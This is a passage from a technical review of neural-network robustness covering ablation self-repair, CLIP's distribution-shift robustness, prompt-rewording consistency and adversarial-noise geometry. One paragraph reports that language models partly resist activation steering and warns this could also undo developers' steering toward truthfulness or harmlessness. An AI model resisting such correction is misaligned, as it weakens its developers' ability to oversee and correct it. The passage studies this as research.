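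Counting routes in this way probably exaggerates the damage, because the network seems to rely mostly on the short routes. Veit and colleagues found that most of the training signal travelled along routes between 10 and 34 layers long. A route through 10 of the 54 modules has a 19% chance of including a module deleted at random, compared with 50% for a route of average length.

The routes are not independent, however. Because f₂ is nonlinear and receives the sum x + f₁(x), its output cannot be split into a share for each route. The comparison with VGG also mixes the effects of architecture and depth, since one layer is a much larger share of a 15-layer network than one module is of a 110-layer network. Depth alone is unlikely to explain why removing any single layer reduced VGG to chance accuracy, but a residual network of similar depth would have been a better comparison.

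Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, repeated the experiment on transformers. They took eight language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 12 to 48 layers, and either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. This range evidently excludes deletion of the first layer, which was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the step that turns tokens into activations, so without it the later layers receive unfamiliar input. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia models, but not in GPT-2.

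In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. The residual connection helps explain this, since both layers' corrections are still added after a swap, and each layer's input differs from the usual one by a single correction.

The middle layers still contribute to accuracy, though. Removing a single layer, which made up 2% to 8% of a model's depth, reduced its accuracy by 5% to 28%. Models with more layers were more robust, as one would expect if each layer does a smaller share of the computation. GPT-2 models were more robust than Pythia models, possibly because they were trained with dropout or because they have fewer weights in each layer. Lad and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

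### The Hydra effect

Distributed robustness could explain all of these results without any change in the remaining layers. McGrath and colleagues looked for such a change in their 7-billion-weight model. It has 32 blocks, each containing an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and tracked the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred next token.

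The experimenters measured a layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the drop in the logit when they ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute their outputs. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with the one it had produced for a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers may depend on the missing information.

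McGrath and colleagues found the reason by measuring the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the preferred token's logit. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

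In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer with a direct effect of 1 therefore lowers the preferred token's logit by about 0.3. The token's odds against a rival with an unchanged logit then fall by 26%, compared with 63% without compensation.

Rushing and Nanda found that the process is less orderly than this average suggests. They ablated attention heads, the smaller units that work in parallel within an attention layer, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

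self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was almost never complete. It also varied greatly between tokens for the same head, from hardly any to more than the original loss, in which case the model did better without the head. A figure like 70% is therefore unreliable for a particular head or input.

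### Rescaling, released brakes and real backups

Some self-repair does not involve later layers at all. Rushing and Nanda saw it even for heads in the last layer of a model where no attention or MLP layer comes afterwards, only the final normalisation. This step divides the running total by a number S that reflects its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains grows. If ℓ is the original logit and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

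(S/S′ − 1) · ℓ + (S/S′) · ΔD

If ℓ is 15, ΔD is −0.5 and S is 2% larger than S′, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the change of scale has apparently repaired more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this as a rough indication.

Rescaling is hardly repair, because it multiplies every token's logit by the same factor and so cannot change their order. It makes the model slightly more confident in whichever answer is ahead after the ablation, even if that answer is wrong.

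In the other mechanism Rushing and Nanda describe, some late neurons routinely cancel part of an earlier head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the usual measure the network has repaired 70% of the damage, even though the intact model never benefited from that 0.7.

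They call this anti-erasure, and a few neurons account for much of it. Each layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 MLP neurons, yet for one head they examined, the single neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where the head mattered most. Different neurons did this on different texts.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was there all along. They asked four language models whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other units further along contributed to the right verdict. The contribution followed a straight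 line:

E(λ) = a + γλ

A unit with a negative γ opposes the signal. If a is 0 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −2 normally and 0 when the signal is absent, like the brake. A standby part that switches on after a failure should instead show a flat line and then a sudden rise. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in these tests, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated for other models and text.

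This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for one-word verdicts on simple statements. It doesn't rule out useful compensation, because a linear response can also act as a backup. If a is 2 and γ is −2, a unit contributes nothing normally and 2 when the signal is gone. Cruise control similarly uses a fixed rule that is always active, adding power in proportion to the speed lost, and it keeps the car moving on a hill.

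GPT-2 small seems to have attention heads that act as real backups for others. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three main heads help the model write "Mary", and earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads reduces the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. To find backups, they compared how much each head mattered before and after the main heads were removed. When they held the backups they found at their normal outputs, removing the main heads did far more harm, so the model's performance had depended on those backups changing their outputs to compensate.

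Removing the main heads and the known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. A network protected in this way can seem very robust until a second loss occurs. Ahmad and colleagues also tested heads from this task, and seven of the ten they could reach followed a straight line with a negative slope. The two studies may therefore describe the same heads, though one emphasises that the response is fixed in advance and the other that it keeps the behaviour going.

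None of these mechanisms restores the missing part, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes something closer to ordinary repair. A model examined a damaged copy, identified the weight matrix at fault and capped its values, which brought the copy's accuracy close to the original's. It also changed 19 other matrices, but those changes alone left the copy broken. The model could make this repair because someone had given it the task and access to the weights.

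### Why networks compensate

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect puzzling because layers aren't normally removed when a model is in use, so the capacity to compensate for a missing one seems to waste weights. They conjectured that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, and that a network that can work without it would then learn better, but nobody has confirmed this "natural dropout".

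Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the running total is a draft of the answer and each layer adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. If an early head fails to copy a name, the draft still lacks that name, and a later head that can copy it does. In support, they found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small start copying names when they receive the input that normally goes to the main heads. Some heads also do less when the experimenter adds their own output to their input, as if the work were already done. But certain basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis probably describes only some of a model's work.

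Models may tolerate the loss of a layer partly because the next layer then has less to undo, which offsets some of the loss. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer in an intact model tends to undo some of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2 in five of the seven model families studied. The correction was stronger when the previous layer's output was stronger. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) traces this cancellation to MLP neurons that damp what they read, by between 10% and 47% per layer in a given direction.

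Training produces this cancellation. In OLMo-7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training, appeared by 21% and then grew stronger. But it can't fully explain self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues found none in GPT-2, which has some of the best-documented backup heads.

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) look for the cause of self-repair in the training data. A news story about a trial may mention a judge, a verdict and a defence lawyer, and each helps to predict the words that follow. A network may develop separate circuits to detect these clues, so if one circuit fails, the others can still identify the subject.

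To test this, Rohweder and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences. In half of the experiments, a hidden variable linked the segments of each sequence, so clues in one segment helped to predict another. In the other half, the sequences had similar surface statistics but no shared variable. When they ablated single heads, the networks trained with the shared variable compensated clearly and the others hardly at all. When they ablated whole layers, the difference was much weaker and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. They also trained larger models. One trained on an artificial grammar compensated more than OLMo-1B, a model trained on real text. Another, trained on sequences with only short-range patterns, did not compensate.

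Rohweder and colleagues' mathematical argument goes further than the measurements support. They conclude that removing one of two such circuits does not lower the right token's score at all on average, but McGrath and colleagues found only about 70% compensation for the layers they ablated. Rohweder and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive because they change the data and leave the architecture alone. If they are right, self-repair is largely intrinsic to learning language, since language is full of clues that point to the same fact. Networks that learn tasks without such overlapping clues should then show less self-repair.

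### Recovery in generated text

A language model reads its own earlier output as it writes, so it can also recover by detecting that the output has gone wrong and starting again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They used activation steering, which pushes a model towards a topic by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. They took these numbers from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

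Researchers asked five models 38 questions about how to do something, and boosted a feature unrelated to the question at every token of the answer. They set the strength so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100, as scored by another language model. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions and asked it how to calculate a probability, it began writing about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The new answer scored 75, although it included an irrelevant law of optics.

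Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered responses, and its final attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved less than 1% of the time. The trait is therefore real but weak, although the count excludes responses that drifted back to the topic without an explicit restart. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Steering in directions derived from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on the sparse autoencoder.

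Reading off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model restart its answer, so a restart need not mean that the model detects interference with its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered answers and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Continued steering therefore seems to make it harder for the model to notice that it is off topic and to correct itself.

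Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the steering continues. In 447 cases, McKenzie and colleagues compared three continuations under steering, using a separate relevance score. The model scored 8.7 with no text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 after its own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half the gain. The rest could come from something internal, or the model's own correction may be a more effective reminder than a generic passage.

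McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 features that responded differently when an answer did not match its question. About half were more active on mismatched answers and the other half less active, so they don't act together as a simple mismatch detector. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. On 20 new questions, the reduction was between 30% and 45%. The features therefore contribute to restarts, but most successful restarts still occurred without them.

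An instruction to stop and return to the topic raised the large model's rate of new attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, and its successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of self-correction also led it to make more attempts, but each attempt was no more likely to succeed. The model may have learned the phrases used in corrections without becoming better at correcting, or the steering may have limited the quality of any second attempt. Training the model while steering it might give a different result.

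This resistance is useful if an attacker is steering the model. But developers also steer models to make them more truthful or less harmful, and the model has no way to distinguish this from an attack. A stronger tendency to return to its original behavior could undo both kinds of steering.

### Errors in reasoning

A wrong step in a long solution is more like the off-topic openings than like steering, because the cause of the mistake has usually passed and only the written error remains. McKenzie and colleagues note that models trained to reason at length often correct themselves mid-solution. Their control experiment on a model without that training suggests that noticing an error may be a bigger obstacle than fixing it.

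In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, repairing half of the slips raised the success rate from 54% to 74%. Repairing only a tenth of them, roughly the rate at which Llama-3.3-70B abandoned the off-topic openings, would raise it to 58%. A wrong number in a calculation is probably harder to spot than a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability. The openings also came from responses in which the steered model later corrected itself, so they may have been unusually easy to recognise as mistakes.

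How often a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of how well it deals with its errors, since the fine-tuned Llama model restarted more often without improving its success rate. A more direct test is to insert a wrong step into a solution the model would otherwise get right and count how often it still reaches the right answer.

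## Ordinary variation in the input

Most disturbances that a model meets in use come from outside and involve no fault in the model. People word the same question differently, a phone takes grainy pictures in poor light, and a hospital replaces its scanner. Nobody chooses these variations to make the model fail, so the average case matters rather than the worst one. But robustness to them is harder to interpret than robustness to bit flips, because a model trained on web data has probably been trained on many of them, including typos and blurred photographs.

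### Effective robustness

Much of the evidence concerns ImageNet, because researchers have built several alternative test sets that show the same kinds of object under different conditions. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs. ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Researchers call such a change from one source of data to another a distribution shift.

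Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. To compare the classifiers, they had to separate robustness from ordinary ability. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model does slightly better on the shifted data, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

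The size of the drop is not a fair measure either, because it normally varies with accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore compared each model with what is typical for its ability. As a reference they used 78 models trained on ImageNet without any step aimed at robustness. Among these models, accuracy on the standard set predicts accuracy on the shifted set very well. For ImageNetV2 the points lie almost exactly on a straight line, once each accuracy p is replotted as log(p/(1 − p)). Let acc₁ and acc₂ be a model's accuracy on the standard and the shifted set, and let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. Then

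effective robustness of f = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose typical models with 80% standard accuracy score 68% on the shifted set, and those with 90% score 80%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −4 points.

Because of the floor effect, a model that sometimes ignores the image and guesses can gain effective robustness as it gets worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also asked whether an intervention raises accuracy on the shifted data. This second test matters for adversarially trained models, which had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. For a common architecture, however, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

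The collection included 86 models deliberately made more robust, but most of the techniques used gave no protection against natural shifts. Robustness to artificial noise and blur was at best a weak guide to robustness on new photographs. Training on more varied data was the only technique that helped with several shifts, and it helped only a little. On the shifts between datasets, a model trained on 11,000 image categories gained 2.1 points, and some models trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. One model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than the line predicts, so more data alone was evidently not enough.

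### CLIP and the source of its robustness

The following year brought a much larger gain from a model that had not trained on ImageNet at all. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which learns from images and the text that accompanies them on the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Let s(i, j) be the similarity between image i and caption j in a batch of training pairs. For each image, training lowers

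−log [ exp( s(i, i)/τ ) / Σⱼ exp( s(i, j)/τ ) ]

where τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. A second term does the same for each caption. The model thus learns to pick out the right caption from all the captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the one most similar to the image.

CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP lost about 6 points, compared with about 12 for most earlier models. Radford and colleagues thought some gain was unsurprising, since a model that has never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns that hold only there. But CLIP also differed from earlier models in several other ways, and learning from language was an obvious possible cause of the gain.

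In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested possible sources of CLIP's robustness one at a time. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on these captions and another on the ordinary category labels, using the same images. The two models had nearly the same effective robustness, and neither came close to CLIP's. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

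They also ran the reverse experiment, on about 15 million captioned Flickr images that do make CLIP robust. They first trained a network on the images alone, then gave it category labels for the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one category name. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was similar, although its training used almost no language.

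Three other explanations failed. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same data changes accuracy but not effective robustness, which rules out dataset size. Different wordings of the category captions made no real difference, and CLIP's type of loss did not help when Fang and colleagues applied it to ImageNet. That left the choice of training images. Language matters only indirectly, because captions make it possible to train on a wide range of pictures that nobody has sorted into categories. If so, nobody engineered the robustness, because the variety came with the captions. Language may still help with other problems. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that more descriptive captions made CLIP less biased towards categories common in its training data.

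Diverse training data does not always make a model more robust. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six web sources and found that none was best on every shift. Images from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. A model trained on a mix of two sources was less robust than one trained on the better source alone, even when the mix included all 30 million images from both. This fits better with the idea that a source helps when it contains images similar to the test images than with the idea that variety itself produces robustness.

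*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) looked for internal traces of the robustness by comparing 16 robust CLIP image networks with less robust ones of the same architecture. Many of the robust networks, but none of the others, had a few output activations far larger than the rest. When the researchers trained robust networks further on ImageNet, the large activations disappeared, along with some of the robustness. The large activations therefore correlate with robustness, but it is unclear whether they contribute to it.

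#### A doubt about the reference

CLIP's advantage also depends on using ImageNet as the standard test. A model trained on ImageNet is tested there on images from the same source as its training data, while CLIP is tested on images from a new source. A CLIP model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet may therefore be more capable in general than an ImageNet-trained model with the same score. When the two are compared on a third set of images, CLIP looks unusually robust, but part of the difference is that it was the stronger model to begin with.

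*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) corrected for this by predicting accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on several standard test sets, chosen to cover the training data of all the models. This correction reduced CLIP's gains. According to Crabbé and colleagues, no model in that study was significantly more robust than the others once the Flickr collection was used as a second reference. CLIP is still more accurate than an ImageNet model on sketches and odd viewpoints, which is what matters to a user, but it is doubtful that its accuracy drops less than one should expect given its training.

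The advantage is limited even when ImageNet is the only reference. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP did better than standard models under natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests.

### Has the model seen it before?

If robustness comes from the training images, CLIP may have done well on sketches simply because the web is full of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in the collection,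 but 35% of those without a close counterpart.

To test whether the similar images were responsible, they trained again without them. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest image in ImageNet's training set. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, but an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would be expected to score only about 14%. The similar images therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage.

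Part of the same team reached a very different conclusion a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the pruned collection still contained millions of drawings and paintings, at least 6.4% of the total. The earlier experiment had removed sketches that resembled the test sketches, but CLIP could still learn from other sketches what a drawing looks like. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers so that 98% of the images classified as natural or as renditions were classified correctly, which meant discarding many usable images. This gave them 57 million natural images, nearly all photographs.

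A CLIP model trained only on photographs scored 17.8% on cleaned-up test sets of renditions, such as drawings, while a model trained on 57 million random LAION images scored 39.6%. On natural images, the first model was slightly better, at 39.7% against 37.0%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised its rendition score to 40.8%, so the lack of renditions accounted for the loss. The ratio between the two kinds of model's scores stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that more photographs would close the gap.

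The two experiments are compatible. CLIP needs to have seen sketches in training, but not ones very similar to those in the test. With no sketches in training, its effective robustness to renditions falls to roughly the level of ImageNet models, though its score of 17.8% is still far above guessing. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer drawings to reach a given score on renditions, so some of what a network learns from photographs carries over.

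This is the most useful experiment on CLIP for the requirement that training must not have included the perturbation. CLIP keeps a little under half of its accuracy on renditions when drawings are removed from the training data, and the rest depends on having trained on them. The result for ObjectNet and similar collections is harder to interpret. The model trained on natural images kept all of its effective robustness there, but its 57 million web photographs surely include many chairs seen from odd angles. Nobody has removed those, and it would be difficult to say which images to remove, because unusual viewpoints are a less clear category than drawings.

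### Distortions meant to be new

Researchers can also invent a kind of image that training is unlikely to have contained, instead of removing a kind from training. The older standard test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, fog and compression artefacts to photographs. These were new to models trained on clean ImageNet pictures when the test appeared, but they are common on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with six highly artificial distortions, each at five strengths. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small, unrelated photographs of matching colour, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

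Their evidence that these distortions are new is reasonable but indirect. They searched LAION for the names of the old corruptions and easily found similar images. They also used a network's internal description of the images to measure each test's distance from LAION, and got about 70 for the new test and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Their third argument, that models do worse on the new images, is weaker because an image can be hard for other reasons, such as a distortion that destroys the information needed to recognise the object.

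They addressed that possibility by training a large model on the distortions themselves. The model had already learned from two billion LAION images and then from ImageNet. The table shows its accuracy in sorting images into 16 broad categories, averaged over the five distortion strengths.

| Distortion | Before practice (%) | After practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
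| Glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Before this practice, the model scored 99.8% on undistorted images and averaged 57.2% over the six distortions. Guessing would score about 6%, so the model kept a little over half of its above-chance accuracy on distortions it had probably never seen. Practice raised the average over the distortions to 87.7%, so the distorted images still contained most of the information, and the unpractised model had missed a good part of it.

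These averages are weak evidence of how models handle new distortions in general. Li and colleagues first tried a wider range, found that current models handled the simpler distortions well, and kept the challenging ones. They also set the highest strength at a level where either people or a mid-sized model could only guess. Both choices lower the scores, so a distortion picked without regard to difficulty would presumably lower them less.

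The comparison with people avoids some of this problem, because people and models saw the same images. Nineteen volunteers had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best of 58 models performed about as well as the best person, though people did better when the lines were at their strongest setting. On the other three distortions, the best model did far better. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on unfamiliar distortions. The models' mistakes overlapped only weakly to moderately with people's, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use clues such as the background.

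This is some of the better evidence that a model can be robust to ordinary-looking inputs beyond those it was trained on. It conflicts less with the experiment on drawings than it might seem, because there too a model kept part of its ability on an unfamiliar kind of image and improved a great deal after seeing examples.

### Does robustness come with mastery?

Language models raise the same issue, and their training data are even harder to control. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, February 2026) proposes that a model's robustness to rewording depends mainly on how well it has mastered the task. A question that is truly easy for a model should stay easy however someone phrases it.

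The study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question appeared in 24 variants, made by combining two wordings, two or four worked examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures. The noise conditions were no noise, spaces replaced with something else (such as tabs), and random characters added at the beginning and end. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

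Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the models and datasets. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and answered 81% to 94% of the questions consistently. The two rose at almost the same rate, with a slope of 1.05. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar pattern in ToRR, a separate benchmark of table questions, where the correlation across datasets was 0.91. They conclude that models will mostly become more robust on their own as they improve, and that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring robustness.

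#### The chance baseline

A correlation between accuracy and consistency could be trivial, since a model that is nearly always right must also give nearly the same answers each time. To rule this out, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the models with a chance baseline. If a model is right with probability p on each variant, and the 24 outcomes are independent, then it is right on all of them with probability

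p²⁴

The baseline is 8% for p = 0.9 and below 1% for p = 0.8. The models exceed it by 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ.

But the outcomes are not independent, because all 24 variants are versions of the same question. A model that always gets the same 90% of questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others is 100% consistent, while the baseline is 8%. A model that knows the answers to 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses at random on every variant of the rest has an accuracy of 95% and a consistency of 90%, close to the real results on IMDB, while the baseline is 29%. A model can beat the baseline by this much just because some questions are easier than others, which is true of any test.

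The measure mixes sensitivity to wording with random variation in the model's answers. A better baseline would come from asking each question 24 times in identical form, at the same temperatures. Any further loss of consistency under the variants would then be due to the changes in the prompt.

The 92.4% correlation does not depend on the baseline, but it is less impressive than it looks. It comes from 54 points, nine models on each of six datasets, and most of the spread in accuracy is between datasets, from an average of 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB. The analysis therefore shows mainly that the six datasets rank in nearly the same order on both measures.

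#### Consistent and wrong

Consistency also differs from robustness in the sense of maintained performance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that changing the prompt had very little effect on average accuracy, even on the difficult datasets. By that standard the models were robust nearly everywhere, including on tasks they had not mastered. But the frequency of changes to individual answers did vary with difficulty, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others. These changes matter to a user who asks only one question.

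A model can also be consistent without being competent. On FinQA, a set of financial questions in ToRR, Llama 3.1 8B was the least accurate of 14 models, with a score of 0.04, but had the highest robustness score, 0.63. ToRR measures how much a model's score on a question varies between versions, and the score doesn't vary if the model fails every version. This is another example of the floor effect, and it means that the relationship between mastery and robustness may not hold among weak models.

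Models of similar accuracy can differ widely in robustness, which is a more serious difficulty for the argument. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within a point of each other on BoolQ, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. The overall trend would predict a gap of about 1 point, and with 100 questions, a gap of 22 points is unlikely to be chance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a difference of 6 points in accuracy went with a 40% difference in consistency. The tables from ToRR contain similar cases. On questions about Wikipedia tables, Qwen2 72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.86 and 0.85, but their robustness scores were 0.75 and 0.61. Something besides mastery must affect robustness, and the study does not identify it.

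Ashury-Tahan and colleagues write that robustness "emerges naturally" with mastery, but that it is not mainly an inherent trait of the model. Both claims can be true, because a model can become robust on some tasks but not others without being built to. But the study can't show that the robustness was unengineered, because the developers of these models, like those of Llama2-7B, may have prepared them for varied prompts.

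### Shifts between users and between hospitals

The variants in that study were mild and kept the meaning of the question, but real users also change what they ask about. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models, to study how prompts vary over time, between groups of users and between places. They trained 81 models with 7 to 14 billion weights on prompts from one period, group or place, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a second model trained on prompts like those in the test.

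The models facing unfamiliar prompts lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was between user groups. Seegmiller and Preum call this a large drop in performance. The figure shows that training on the right prompts gives a reliable advantage, but it doesn't show how much worse the other answers were. Answers that were only slightly worse could lose just as often, so the 73% should not be read as a drop in accuracy.

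The advantage seems to come from familiarity. The researchers tested every pair of the eight user groups in both directions, and models usually won on their own group's prompts and lost on the other group's, with an average loss rate of 88%. If one group's data were simply better, for instance because its members used a stronger OpenAI model, the model trained on it would win on both groups' prompts, and the average loss rate would stay near 50%. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to follow instructions well makes a model equally good for everyone.

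In medical imaging, the choice of test can hide such weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) examined twelve large models trained on microscope images of tissue. Researchers often test such models by splitting a dataset at random, which puts very similar images on both sides of the split. Yajnik and colleagues instead grouped the images by similarity and kept each group on one side. They measured performance as the probability that a model ranks a random diseased sample above a random healthy one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

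Average performance fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.23. The largest fall was on a dataset whose usual split puts images from the same patients in both the training and test sets. The better tissue models lost about 0.07, and some older and smaller networks lost up to 0.36. Increasing model size beyond a few hundred million weights helped little. The researchers also altered the images with noise, stain changes and rotation, but they searched for the most harmful setting each time, so those results don't describe ordinary noise.

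Given the tissue results, it is risky to treat a high score as a sign of robustness, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest one can do. A model may score well because the test resembles its training data, and that resemblance will also make its answers look stable. A hospital with a different scanner, or a company whose customers write differently from the people in the training set, needs a test on data as unfamiliar to the model as its own.

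## Inputs chosen to cause failure

An attacker searches for changes that make a model fail, whereas a hospital's new scanner alters images without regard to the model's weaknesses. The two ordinarily trained classifiers that Bai and colleagues compared scored 0% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255. Random noise of the same size usually makes almost no difference. Part of this gap comes from geometry and should appear in almost any classifier with many inputs.

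### Why tolerance of noise comes free

A linear classifier chooses between two answers by the sign of

f(x) = w · x + b

where x is the list of d input numbers and w a list of d weights. The points where f is zero form a flat boundary, and the distance from x to that boundary is r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. An attacker who knows w moves x straight towards the boundary, so a change of length r is enough.

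Random noise mostly goes in other directions. Suppose it adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation s to each input. The total length of the noise is then about s√d, because d squares of average size s² add up. But only the part of the noise that points at the boundary matters, and this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, however many inputs there are. Therefore

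chance of a flip = Φ(−r/s)

length of the noise ≈ s · √d

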